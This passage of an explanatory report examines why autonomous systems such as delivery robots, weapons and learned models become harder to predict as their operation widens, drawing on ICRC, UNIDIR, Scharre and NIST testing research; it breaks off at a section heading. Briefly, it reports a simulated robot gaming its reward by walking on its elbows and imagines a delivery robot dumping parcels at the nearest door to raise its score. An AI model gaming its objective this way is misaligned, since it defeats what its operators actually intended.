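# Why autonomous systems become harder to predict as their time, area, senses, decisions and actions expand

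## What it means to predict an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, perceives, decides and acts on a task without a person approving each step. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars all fit this definition. A self-driving car is far harder to predict than a thermostat, and in city traffic it can surprise even the engineers who built it.

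Much of the vocabulary for discussing that difference comes from a debate about weapons. Diplomats have met for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms-control treaty, to consider whether to restrict weapons that pick their own targets, and the experts who advise them have had to define "predictable". Their definitions also suit civilian machines, since the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) drew on experience with civilian robots in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019).

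### The cycle and the five dimensions of operation

The ICRC describes an autonomous system as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. Sensors take in information, control software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without further human intervention. It helps to divide thinking into two steps, because a machine can understand its situation correctly and still choose badly. The cycle then has four steps: perceiving, reasoning, selecting and acting. Each action changes the surroundings, or the machine's place in them, so the next cycle starts from a slightly different situation.

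A delivery robot at first carries post along a single office corridor. Its sensor detects an object ahead, its software works out that the way is blocked, it selects "stop" from a short list of options, and it stops. Later the owner upgrades the robot and sends it across a city. The robot still follows these four steps, but its operation has expanded along five dimensions: time, area, senses, decisions and actions.

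| Dimension of operation | In the corridor | Across the city |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | A few minutes per trip | All day, with many deliveries between checks |
| Area and variety of surroundings | One floor, steady lighting | Pavements, road crossings, building sites, crowds, rain |
| Sensing | One distance sensor | Cameras, several distance sensors, satellite positioning |
| Complexity of decisions | Whether the way is clear | Which route to take, which parcel comes first, whether a driver will give way |
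| Range of actions | Forward, back, stop | Also steering, crossing roads, calling lifts, unlocking its hatch |

The ICRC includes all five factors in its account of what affects predictability, though it does not present them as a list of five. It names the timeframe of operation, the area, the environment, the number of sensor inputs, the complexity of the task and the algorithm, and the options available to the system. Its view that greater complexity makes systems less predictable is an expert judgement supported by examples, not measurements.

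In the corridor, a programmer could come close to writing out the robot's moves in advance. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous, with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve those goals under those uncertainties without outside intervention. The uncertainties matter because engineers with perfect knowledge of the machine and its environment could simply program every move beforehand. Antsaklis compares an airport train with a car. The train runs on fixed rails with a clear path, and its uncertainties come mainly from passengers getting on and off. Even a car that never leaves its lane has to cope with traffic lights, other drivers who change lanes without warning, pedestrians, and weather that affects its sensors and braking distance. Antsaklis calculates the level of autonomy by multiplying the measure of the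 goals by the measure of the uncertainties, so a machine that reaches the same goals under more uncertainty has more autonomy.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes these systems as pursuing goals in "complex and unpredictable environments" with little human intervention. An owner who sends a robot into a city therefore deliberately gives up knowing each move it will make, because nobody could have listed the right moves beforehand.

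*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, its ability to determine the best course of action. People grant machines more autonomy as the machines become more intelligent, but doing so remains the owner's choice. A robot with an excellent route planner that must ask a dispatcher before every crossing has considerable intelligence but little autonomy.

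### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task as intended under stated conditions. The ICRC in effect treats it as a measure of how often the system fails. Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what the system will do or what will result. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together.

Suppose the corridor robot fails once in every hundred trips, always because somebody has shut the fire door. A porter who checks the door can predict every failure. Suppose the city robot fails only once in every ten thousand trips, but nobody can find a pattern. The city robot is a hundred times more reliable, but its failures are much harder to predict. Someone who predicts that every trip will succeed will nearly always be right, but still won't know which trip will fail.

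Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* compares two hypothetical errors, one predictable and one not. If tests show that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat from a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until after it has fired. Both errors make the system less reliable, but soldiers can guard against only the camera's error because they know about it in advance.

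A system can also succeed by moves that nobody foresaw. *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, discusses the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of drones that coordinate with one another. Observers may be unable to predict what any single drone will do. The article argues that this uncertainty makes the swarm harder to defend against, and so more reliable at its overall objective. This shows that high reliability and unpredictable moves are compatible. Whether this swarm has achieved both remains open, because the argument relies on capabilities that the manufacturer advertises.

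In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ethicist Wallach (2016) told the diplomats that they needed a definition of predictability only because engineering standards of reliability are no longer enough for machines that can learn. Only a law of physics is absolutely predictable, he said, so predictability comes in degrees and could in theory be expressed as a probability. His definition, however, requires both that the system behave as anticipated and that this behaviour produce the intended result. A robot that jams at the fire door, exactly as the porter expected, would therefore not count as predictable. The ICRC avoids this problem by separating the two ideas.

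### Knowing the process and knowing the outcome

The ICRC distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, a person knows how the system carries out its task. In the broad sense, the person knows what will result from switching it on in particular circumstances.

Its main illustration is the anti-personnel landmine, a very simple autonomous device. A mine may detonate every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it highly reliable and, in the narrow sense, highly predictable. But the soldier who lays it does not know who or what will set it off, or when. An anti-radar loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, presents the same problem. It may reliably attack only one type of radar signal, but its user does not know which radar it will strike, where, or whether civilians will be nearby. Neither device needs sophisticated software to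 be unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings determine when and where it acts.

The same applies to the delivery robot if its one fixed rule is to stop whenever anything comes within a metre. Its process is equally easy to understand in the corridor and on a city pavement, but its outcome is fairly easy to predict only in the corridor. On the pavement, the rule may leave a parcel stuck behind a street market for an hour. If the owner replaces the rule with software that has learned from data, the process also becomes hard to understand. The ICRC considers machine-learning systems much less predictable than systems with pre-defined rules, because neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what the software has learned.

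The ICRC calls the narrow sense a component of the broad one, but one of its own comparisons suggests that the two are less closely connected. It compares reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to reach a goal, to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which route it will take or when it will arrive. Similarly, a customer may be confident that a parcel will come by evening without knowing which streets the robot will use. That is probably enough for the customer, but a pedestrian on one of those streets has more interest in the route.

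UNIDIR draws a different distinction, between technical and operational predictability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) starts from the demand that artificial intelligence should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. At an event on the same subject, UNIDIR asked what predictability means in each sense. Technical predictability concerns the machine's performance, in particular whether it will do the job in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability concerns whether the people who deploy the machine can anticipate what it will do in a real setting. A city robot might drive as well on its rounds as it did on the test track while its dispatcher still cannot tell which way it will turn at the next junction.

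Data problems can reduce a system's technical predictability. Spazian and her co-authors list incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data met in deployment as common problems. A robot trained in corridors and then sent outdoors would face such a difference. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still names the quality, availability and biases of data as a source of unpredictable outcomes. Operational predictability also depends on the user. Spazian and her colleagues report that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it varies with the environment and with how well the people involved can understand the system. The engineer who designed the robot and the clerk who dispatches it may differ widely in how much of its behavior they can predict.

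### Control and the boundary of good behaviour

An operator wants to predict a system in order to keep control of it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, gives two conditions for effective control where nobody supervises the machine from moment to moment:

- The operator can accurately predict the system's behaviour in the environment where it is working, including its limitations and the conditions under which it will fail.
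- The operator can take corrective action if the system does not behave as the operator intended.

Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intended. A system can fail in this sense without any part breaking, as when a robot takes a legal short cut through a funeral procession.

Good prediction can make up for a limited ability to correct a system, and the reverse is also true. The owner can leave the corridor robot alone because its behaviour is easy to predict. During a city trial, a supervisor who walks beside the robot with a stop button can stop it when it does something she did not predict. Once the robot is out of sight, correcting it takes longer, so it could do more harm in the meantime. Scharre calls this possible harm "damage potential".

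The ICRC says that to correct an autonomous system, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening. Supervisors have not always had enough time, and air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could deactivate them. Stopping the system may not be safe either, since an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air and a delivery robot should not halt in the middle of a road. Correction also depends partly on prediction, because the supervisor needs some idea of what the machine is about to do in order to judge when to step in.

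Scharre cautions that complex autonomous systems are not necessarily "unpredictable", as they are commonly described. They may behave predictably and safely under most operating conditions. But the possible conditions are too numerous to test one by one, so nobody can confidently verify the system's behaviour under all of them. The operator therefore becomes less certain where the system will fail, though they may know well how it behaves under ordinary conditions.

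His account of the F-22 fighter is a good illustration. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the aircraft suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Everybody knew that the line existed. Testing had not identified how the software would respond to it. (Scharre takes the story from a retired general's remarks on CNN, not from an accident report.)

Spazian and her co-authors, by contrast, refer to the "inherently unpredictable" character of autonomous weapons. The phrase is defensible if it means that a weapon's surroundings determine when and where it acts, as with the mine, but misleading if it describes how often the weapon goes wrong. Scharre's wording is more useful to an operator, who can keep a system within the conditions where its behaviour is known, for instance by limiting its time and area of operation. The machine's build also limits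 what it can do, so a delivery robot with a low top speed and no arms can block a doorway but cannot burgle a house.

### Acting at cross-purposes

Some failures leave a task undone, as when a wheel comes off. In others, the system keeps working, but its actions prevent somebody from getting what they wanted from it. This report calls the second kind "cross-purpose action", which is a descriptive phrase rather than an established technical term. It doesn't imply that the machine has hostile intentions.

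One way an autonomous system can be unpredictable is by acting against its operator's purpose. The ICRC mentions a simulated six-legged robot whose designers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, which reduced the contact to zero. A delivery robot scored on parcels dropped off per hour might leave them all at the nearest door.

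In the other form, a system acts against another system that serves the same purpose. Two delivery robots from one fleet might meet in a narrow passage and each keep backing up to make way for the other, so neither gets through. The Oxford Internet Institute reports broadly similar unexpected conflicts among relatively simple Wikipedia bots and among small groups of more sophisticated chatbots. Each machine may do just what its designer wrote, so inspecting either one alone could miss the problem.

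### Three claims about failure

People who say that wider operation makes autonomous systems harder to predict are often making several claims at once. In UNIDIR's announcement of a later report on data problems, Holland Michel says that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", which are three different claims. The Oxford Internet Institute calls a larger system of more autonomous bots "more complex and hence unpredictable", but the step from complexity to unpredictability needs an argument.

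A history is the complete sequence of what a system observes and does during a run. The space of possible unreliability is the set of histories in which the system departs from what its operator intended. This set can grow without making such a departure more likely.

**There are more ways to fail.** Every additional minute, street, sensor reading, choice or action adds to the set of possible histories, and some of the added ones will be bad. Reasoning and counting can largely establish this without accident records.

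**The claim that failure is more likely** is about how often bad histories occur, so it needs evidence from operation. The set of possible histories can grow while the chance of failure falls. For example, a camera adds histories in which low sun dazzles the robot, but it may still prevent far more collisions than it causes. Scharre says that failures in complex systems may be unlikely yet inevitable over a long enough time, but "inevitable" doesn't specify a rate. It is compatible with one failure a week or one in thirty years.

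**Failure is harder to foresee.** This claim is about what people know, and we can test it by comparing what they expected with what happened. A city robot that breaks down whenever it snows may have many ways to fail and may fail often all winter, but its dispatcher can still foresee most of its failures from the weather forecast.

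## Why the number of possible failures multiplies

We can start testing the claim that wider operation adds ways to fail by counting a machine's possible histories, which are the sequences of things it could sense and do. For a first estimate, we list the possibilities at each step and multiply their numbers together. The total becomes enormous even for a robot confined to one corridor.

### Counting the corridor robot's histories

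Suppose the owner refits the corridor robot with five yes-or-no sensors. Three detect whether something is ahead, to the left and to the right respectively, one detects whether the fire door is open, and one detects whether the battery is low. Together they can give 2⁵, or 32, different readings. The robot takes one combined reading at each step and then acts. Two steps can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 different sequences of readings, and ten steps can produce 32¹⁰, or about a million billion (10¹⁵).

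| Robot and run | Possible observation histories | Time to check them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Five sensors, ten steps | 32¹⁰, about 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| Six sensors, ten steps | 64¹⁰, about 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |
| Five sensors, twenty steps | 32²⁰, about 10³⁰ | 40 million billion years |

A sixth sensor doubles the possible readings at each of the ten steps, so it multiplies the total by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Doubling the length of the run squares the total. In general, a robot with *s* yes/no sensors that runs for *n* steps has 2^(*s* × *n*) possible observation histories. The total grows exponentially with both numbers, meaning each additional sensor or step multiplies it by a fixed factor.

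A history also includes what the robot does. If its software follows a fixed rule, each reading leads to one action, and the readings alone determine the history. If the choice of action can vary, as when the software picks partly at random, we have to count the actions too. With four actions (forward, back, stop and turn round), each step has 32 × 4 = 128 possibilities, and ten steps have about 10²¹.

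The number of actions affects the total less than the number of sensors does. The total grows as a power law in the number of actions, because the formula raises that number to a fixed power, here the tenth. Doubling the actions from four to eight therefore multiplies the total by 1,024, whereas doubling the sensors from five to ten squares the number of observation histories.

If the robot could appear anywhere at each step, the number of possible routes would also grow as the tenth power of the number of places. But a real robot can only move to a neighbouring spot. If it has four possible moves at each step, doubling the floor area at most doubles the number of routes, because it doubles the number of starting places.

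The number of possible rules is one measure of how complex the robot's decisions can be. A fixed rule assigns one of four actions to each of 32 readings, so there are 4³², or about 10¹⁹, possible rules. Adding a sixth sensor raises the number to 4⁶⁴, or about 10³⁸. If the five-sensor robot also uses its previous reading, its rule has to cover 1,024 pairs of readings, and the number of possible rules has 617 digits. The robot runs only one of these rules, but a programmer or a training procedure has to pick it from all the others.

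All of these figures are upper limits. The fire door cannot open and close at every step, and a low battery stays low until somebody charges it. If only three readings could follow any reading, ten steps would produce about 630,000 histories instead of 10¹⁵, and a computer could check them all in under a second. But each further step would triple the total, so a longer run would soon be as hard to check as before.

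### State-space explosion

The state space is the set of all conditions that a system and its surroundings can be in. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes a "state-space explosion" in military machines. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, produced the paper for the Pentagon's testing office.

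They trace this growth to cheap memory and processing power, which made new kinds of software practical. This software combines data from several types of sensor into a "world model", a database of the surroundings and the machine's own condition. It then generates possible courses of action, rather than choosing from a fixed list as older software did, and ranks them according to the mission and the current situation. A single decision can therefore depend on the current inputs, the contents of memory, the mission and the available actions, so the number of combinations is roughly the product of all four. Feedback loops and training data make it harder to trace how the software reaches a decision. If the machine goes on learning after delivery, its engineers may not even be able to predict which states it could reach.

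Sparrow and colleagues contrast these machines with anti-lock brakes. An anti-lock system pumps the brakes when the signal from an easily understood sensor crosses a threshold. Its behavior depends on very few quantities, so ordinary testing works. The same is true of smart cruise control and hands-free parking. As carmakers add sensors and give the software control of steering, acceleration and braking together, the number of relevant quantities rises until nobody can test every combination. Sparrow and colleagues do not say how many quantities that takes.

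Testers could learn a good deal about a huge number of combinations from a small representative sample, just as a pollster can learn about a hundred million voters from a thousand interviews. But according to Sparrow and colleagues, testers are unlikely to know how often each combination will occur in use, so they cannot tell whether their sample is representative. The researchers also argue that the software's responses are so nonlinear that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the action. A good result in one condition is then weak evidence about similar conditions.

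Combining people and machines enlarges the state space even faster. Sparrow and colleagues imagine a radar system that alerts an operator to threats, and an operator who keeps missing one type of threat. The radar may fail to detect the threat. The software may misclassify it, decide that it doesn't call for an alert, or choose a poor way to give the alert. The operator may overlook the alert. Since each of these five faults may be present or absent, there are 31 possible explanations with at least one fault.

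The paper also introduces the "failure surface", which grows when machines take over mental tasks from people. Its authors give examples of three quite different problems:

- People avoid some mistakes through training and common sense. Engineers who hand the task to a machine have to test for those mistakes explicitly.
- Machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once.
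- A machine may decide too quickly, or too far away, for a person to supervise it properly.

Only the common-sense example clearly adds new ways to fail. Shared design makes one failure more damaging, and excessive speed makes a failure harder to correct. The idea of a growing failure surface therefore covers more than a growing set of faulty histories.

The paper is an expert argument, not a measurement, and it doesn't count the states of any real system. It also notes that programmes adding only a little autonomy to an existing vehicle, comparable to anti-lock brakes, do not necessarily face the explosion.

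### From more histories to more failures

A large number of histories does not by itself mean a large number of faulty ones. The full argument runs as follows:

- Widening any dimension of operation multiplies the possible histories.
- Designers and testers specify or check the intended behaviour for only some of those histories.
- The faulty share of histories does not shrink as fast as the total grows.
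- Therefore the set of faulty histories, the space of possible unreliability, grows.

The corridor count supports the claim about multiplication, as long as the added sensors, steps or actions can vary. Engineers largely agree that specifications are incomplete. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe many automated machines as working in an "open context", where nobody can define the desirable behaviour for every possible set of conditions. They call the resulting mismatch between the intended function and the specified one a semantic gap. For example, the robot's owner may never have considered whether it should carry on with the post, pull over or leave the building if a fire drill fills the corridor with people.

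Checking is incomplete for similar reasons. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, warn that complete assurance may be intractable when a system has a large range of possible inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on self-driving cars, starts from the premise that no one can list every conceivable driving situation, and calls instead for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

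However, an unchecked history may still be free of faults, because incomplete checking only lets existing faults survive. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about the share of histories that are faulty.

The number of faulty histories is the total number of histories multiplied by the faulty share. If one in a thousand of the corridor robot's 10¹⁵ histories is faulty, there are 10¹² faulty histories. The sixth sensor multiplies the total by 1,024. Even if the engineers use that sensor to cut the faulty share a hundredfold, the number of faulty histories rises about tenfold. To keep the number level, they would have to cut the share by a factor of 1,024, and do the same again for the next sensor.

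### Why a larger set need not mean more frequent failure

Suppose the owner installs the sixth sensor but never connects it to the software that makes decisions. Each old history splits into 1,024 new ones that differ only in a signal the software never receives. There are now 1,024 times as many faulty histories, but the robot moves as it did before and fails just as often.

The probability of failure depends on how likely each history is, as well as on how many histories contain a failure. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at each step, nine of them acceptable. If it is equally likely to choose any of the ten, the chance that its first 50 actions are all acceptable is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance is higher if the robot is more likely to choose acceptable actions, so a long run won't necessarily include a failure.

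No useful system chooses at random. If the robot picks an acceptable action 99.99% of the time, and each choice is independent of the others, it completes 50 steps without an unacceptable action about 99.5% of the time. There are still 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of actions, and about 99.5% of them still contain at least one unacceptable action, but the robot rarely follows those sequences. Even small errors compound over a long enough run, but their speed of compounding depends on the error rate at each step, not on the number of possible sequences.

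The number of possible histories matters more for predicting failures, because a tester who can run only a fixed number of trials covers a smaller fraction of the histories as that number grows. How well she can still predict failures depends on how much each trial reveals about the histories she has not tried.

### When one check covers many histories

If the corridor robot reacts only to its current reading, its rule is a table with 32 entries. A programmer can check those entries instead of all 10¹⁵ histories and know what the robot will do at every step, whatever order the readings come in.

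Some faults depend on the order of events. A robot might back away from an obstacle, find the way clear, move forward and meet the obstacle again, all day long, although each move looks sensible by itself. Engineers can catch such faults without listing every possible sequence of events. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes a method that starts with a map of the machine's possible states and the changes that lead from one to another. Some of these changes are the machine's own actions, and others are outside its control. An algorithm then searches for a region of the map that contains no bad states, that no uncontrolled change can take the machine out of, and from which the machine can still reach its target. A machine that stays within that region avoids the bad states however long it runs.

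When the map of the surroundings is finite, algorithms can compute all the plans that meet the machine's goals. Sifakis says this does not work when the surroundings are infinite or very complex, so the machine has to plan a limited number of steps ahead while running. A thermostat needs only a simple written rule to switch the heater on and off, so Sifakis calls it automated rather than autonomous. An automatic train shuttle usually has a written controller for safety, and computes other commands as it runs to improve comfort and adapt to its load. Robots that play chess or football, and self-driving cars, work out their plans during operation, so their designers have no complete table of responses to inspect.

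The corridor table also shows that a count of faulty histories can be misleading. If one of the 32 entries is wrong, and a history is called faulty when it includes the reading for that entry, about 27% of the ten-step histories are faulty. If the sixth sensor lets the engineers narrow the mistake to one entry out of 64, the faulty share falls to about 15%, but the number of faulty histories rises roughly 550-fold. In both cases the robot has only one wrong entry, and correcting it reduces the number of faulty histories to zero.

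So the claim that the faulty share shrinks too slowly is false for a system whose rule is right everywhere, however many histories it has. The claim is more plausible where designers cannot write or inspect the whole rule. Between these cases, the difficulty of testing depends on how many conditions must coincide to expose a hidden mistake. If only a few must coincide, testers can find most mistakes with a tiny fraction of the possible tests.

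### How many conditions it takes to trigger a failure

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted how many conditions must hold together for ordinary software to fail. Suppose a microwave oven fails only when somebody sets it to high power and 20 minutes. That failure needs two conditions, so a tester who tried every pair of settings would find it.

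Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large system that NASA was developing to manage scientific data, and compared them with earlier findings on other software. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complicated flaw caused a failure only when four conditions occurred together. More than 70% of the documented failures in early releases of a web browser and a web server required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. Even the spectacular loss of the Ariane 5 rocket required only one operating condition, a horizontal velocity higher than its predecessor's.

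Another of the systems they discuss, the Remote Agent, was itself autonomous and planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. An earlier study had found that testing every pair of input values detected over 80% of the bugs that affected whether its planning software could find a workable plan, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces. The study did not establish how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs.

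These findings matter because one test can cover many combinations at once. The six tests below cover every pair of values for the corridor robot's five sensors. Any two columns together contain all four combinations of yes and no.

| Test | Object ahead | Object to the left | Object to the right | Fire door open | Battery low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
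| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Testers call such a table a covering array. Six tests can also cover every pair for ten yes/no sensors, although the number of possible readings rises from 32 to 1,024. But the tests above would miss a fault that appears only when there is an object ahead, an object to the right and an open fire door, because no row contains all three. Catching every fault that depends on three sensors takes a larger array.

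Kuhn and colleagues give a more realistic example, a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which makes 10²⁰ possible combinations. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 different groups of four inputs at once. About 20,000 tests could therefore cover every combination of values for any four inputs. The required number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but it grows much faster with the number of values per input and the number of conditions a fault needs. If each input has *v* values and a fault needs *t* conditions, the minimum is about *v*ᵗ tests. With ten values, that means 100 tests for pairs, 10,000 for groups of four and a million for groups of six.

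NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing of this kind "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason" and says that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* states that nobody has since found a failure that involved more than six factors. These records contain only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A failure that needed ten conditions would be rare and hard to reproduce, so it would be less likely to be recorded. Also, 233 of the 342 medical recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions involved. Kuhn and colleagues also considered whether the bugs left in released products would be the hardest to trigger. Their data did not clearly support this, since the failures in medical devices already on sale were easier to trigger than those in the NASA system still under development.

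Two of the method's conditions are hard for autonomous systems to meet. Kuhn and colleagues assume that each input has a small set of distinct values, or that testers can divide a continuous range into classes within which the software behaves alike. They also warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events, and mention the Mars Pathfinder, whose software locked up after a complex series of events. A robot's surroundings vary continuously, and each action affects what it senses next. Testing the corridor robot with a covering array of single readings could reveal a wrong entry in its table and still miss the endless shuffling back and forth.

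### Whether this carries over to learned systems

NIST's evidence comes from conventional software, where a fault often lies in a condition that somebody wrote. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so it has no list of such conditions to inspect, and it is not obvious what should count as a factor. Rueß and Burton note that changing a single pixel in a picture can make a deep network give the wrong output. The same change may do nothing in a different picture, so the failure depends on the other pixels as well.

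Researchers have defined test coverage in several ways. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCT, which is designed to cover combinations of neuron activity in a network, and LV-CIT, which covers combinations of the labels that a picture can carry. DeepCT can take a lot of computation on large networks because the neurons have too many combinations. In simulated driving, *WM-Cov* (2026) measures how well a set of tests covers single features of a scene and pairs of features, on the grounds that driving failures often come from how the context and the vehicles' behaviour interact.

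In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four vision-language models, which are programs that answer written questions about pictures. They altered each picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it or changing its brightness, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. They then tried all 400 combinations of altered picture and altered question for each of 1,500 questions.

For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, Wan and Wang selected the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and with each alteration applied alone. The models answered between 26% and 29% of these questions incorrectly under at least one combination of alterations, but failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on them. In one example, a model correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained a few garbled characters, but answered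 "brown" when both changes were made.

Both percentages are correct, but they count different things. If the failures had been spread at random, a failure rate of 0.5% over 400 tests per question would have affected about 87% of the questions. The observed share was much lower because the failures clustered, with about seven for each affected question. About 90% of the failures occurred again when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, so random error explains little of the result.

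They then measured how many of the affected questions a small covering array would find. They treated the type and strength of each alteration as separate factors, so 25 tests covered every pair of values. On average, these tests found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Testing the strongest alterations first found 65% to 68%, but many failures occurred in combinations where one of the two alterations was slightly milder than the strongest.

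This is consistent with the finding that few factors cause most failures. If we treat the altered picture as one factor and the altered question as another, every failure in this experiment involves at most two factors. But each factor has 20 values, so by Kuhn's formula, covering every pair takes 20², or 400, tests, which is the whole collection. Neighbouring values did not behave alike, so testers could not safely group them into classes to reduce the number of tests. The models were fairly small, with at most eight billion adjustable parameters, and Wan and Wang caution that larger ones may fail at different rates.

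The failures were somewhat predictable, however. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had caused the other models to fail, and the top 25 were enough to find about 80% of the affected questions. Choosing combinations by past failures worked better than covering the possibilities evenly.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that learned systems have some regularity. The researchers tested five networks on tasks such as recognising road signs, and altered the inputs with effects such as blur and overexposure at several levels of severity. For each combination, they measured the share of inputs the network still classified correctly.

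If the alterations acted independently, multiplying their separate effects would predict their joint effect. A network that keeps 90% accuracy under one alteration, 80% under another and 70% under a third would keep about 50% under all three. Since alterations often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a second program on the results for single alterations and pairs, and used it to predict the results for groups of three and four. Its average error was under 7% for whole groups of tests, but its error was as high as 11 percentage points in some of the harshest conditions, where all three alterations were severe.

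The number of tests this method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of alterations, not exponentially. With four alterations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, it needs 171 tests instead of 1,296. With ten, it would need 1,176 instead of about 60 million. But Arif and colleagues did not go beyond four alterations, so it is unknown whether the predictions would hold up with more.

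Their results are compatible with those of Wan and Wang because Arif and colleagues estimated average accuracy across many inputs, while Wan and Wang looked for the individual questions on which a model would fail. Suppose the city robot's owner tests how well it reads signs in fog, glare and rain, one at a time and in pairs. She may then be able to estimate fairly well how often it will misread a sign when all three occur together, without knowing which signs it will misread.

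## Longer operation

The longer a machine runs, the more sequences of events are possible. Whether this makes the machine more likely to fail or harder to predict depends on what happens to errors over time. They may simply add up, or an early mistake may make later ones more likely. Differences too small to measure may grow until they change the outcome, and the machine itself may change while it is in service.

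### Independent errors

Suppose a machine has a probability *p* of making an error at each step, and a single error ruins the task. If errors are independent, its chance of completing *T* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. A machine that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37%, and 500 steps less than 1%.

A machine with a 1% chance of error at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing 693. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it can make an error only about once in 10,000 steps.

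The machine is no more likely to fail at its hundredth step than at its first, so a longer run is more likely to contain a failure only because it has more steps. An operator who knows the error rate can predict what share of runs will fail, but not when a particular run will fail.

If errors are minor, don't stop the work and don't lead to further errors, the error rate is easier to predict over a longer run. A robot that damages an average of one parcel in every hundred could easily damage none or three in a batch of 100. Over 10,000 parcels, it will usually damage between 80 and 120. The owner can therefore budget more accurately for a year's breakages than for a day's.

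### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose the city robot learned to drive by imitating recordings of a careful human driver. The driver kept to the middle of the pavement, so the recordings show almost no driving near the kerb. If the robot drifts towards the kerb, it has learned little about how to get back and is more likely to make a second mistake, which may take it even further from anything in the recordings.

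We can measure the damage by counting the robot's wrong steps. Let *ε* be its chance of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, it gets every step after its first mistake wrong.

- If the first mistake comes at step 1, it costs *T*. At step 2 it costs *T* − 1, and so on down to 1 at the last step.
- The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most *ε*.
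- The expected cost is therefore at most *ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), which equals *εT*(*T* + 1)/2.

For long runs this is about *εT*²/2, so doubling the run can roughly quadruple the expected cost. If the robot instead returned to familiar ground after every mistake, the expected cost would be *εT*, and doubling the run would only double the cost. The table shows both cases for a robot that makes a mistake once in a thousand familiar steps.

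| Length of run | Expected wrong steps if the robot always recovers | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

The growth eventually slows, because a robot cannot get more steps wrong than it takes.

This quadratic growth is a well-known result of the roboticists Ross and Bagnell, and *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) restates it for systems trained only on an expert's examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. Engineers train the robot on recordings of the expert and then let it drive. The expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot gets into, including those near the kerb. The engineers add these examples to the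 earlier ones, retrain the robot and repeat the process.

Because the robot now learns from the situations its own mistakes create, Ross and his co-authors could guarantee that its expected mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the run. The number of training rounds needed also grows nearly in proportion to that length. An expert has to be available throughout training, and the partly trained robot needs somewhere safe to make mistakes.

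The quadratic result is an upper limit, and many imitating systems do better. A robot in a corridor may bump into a wall and return to the middle without any special training.

### Small differences that grow

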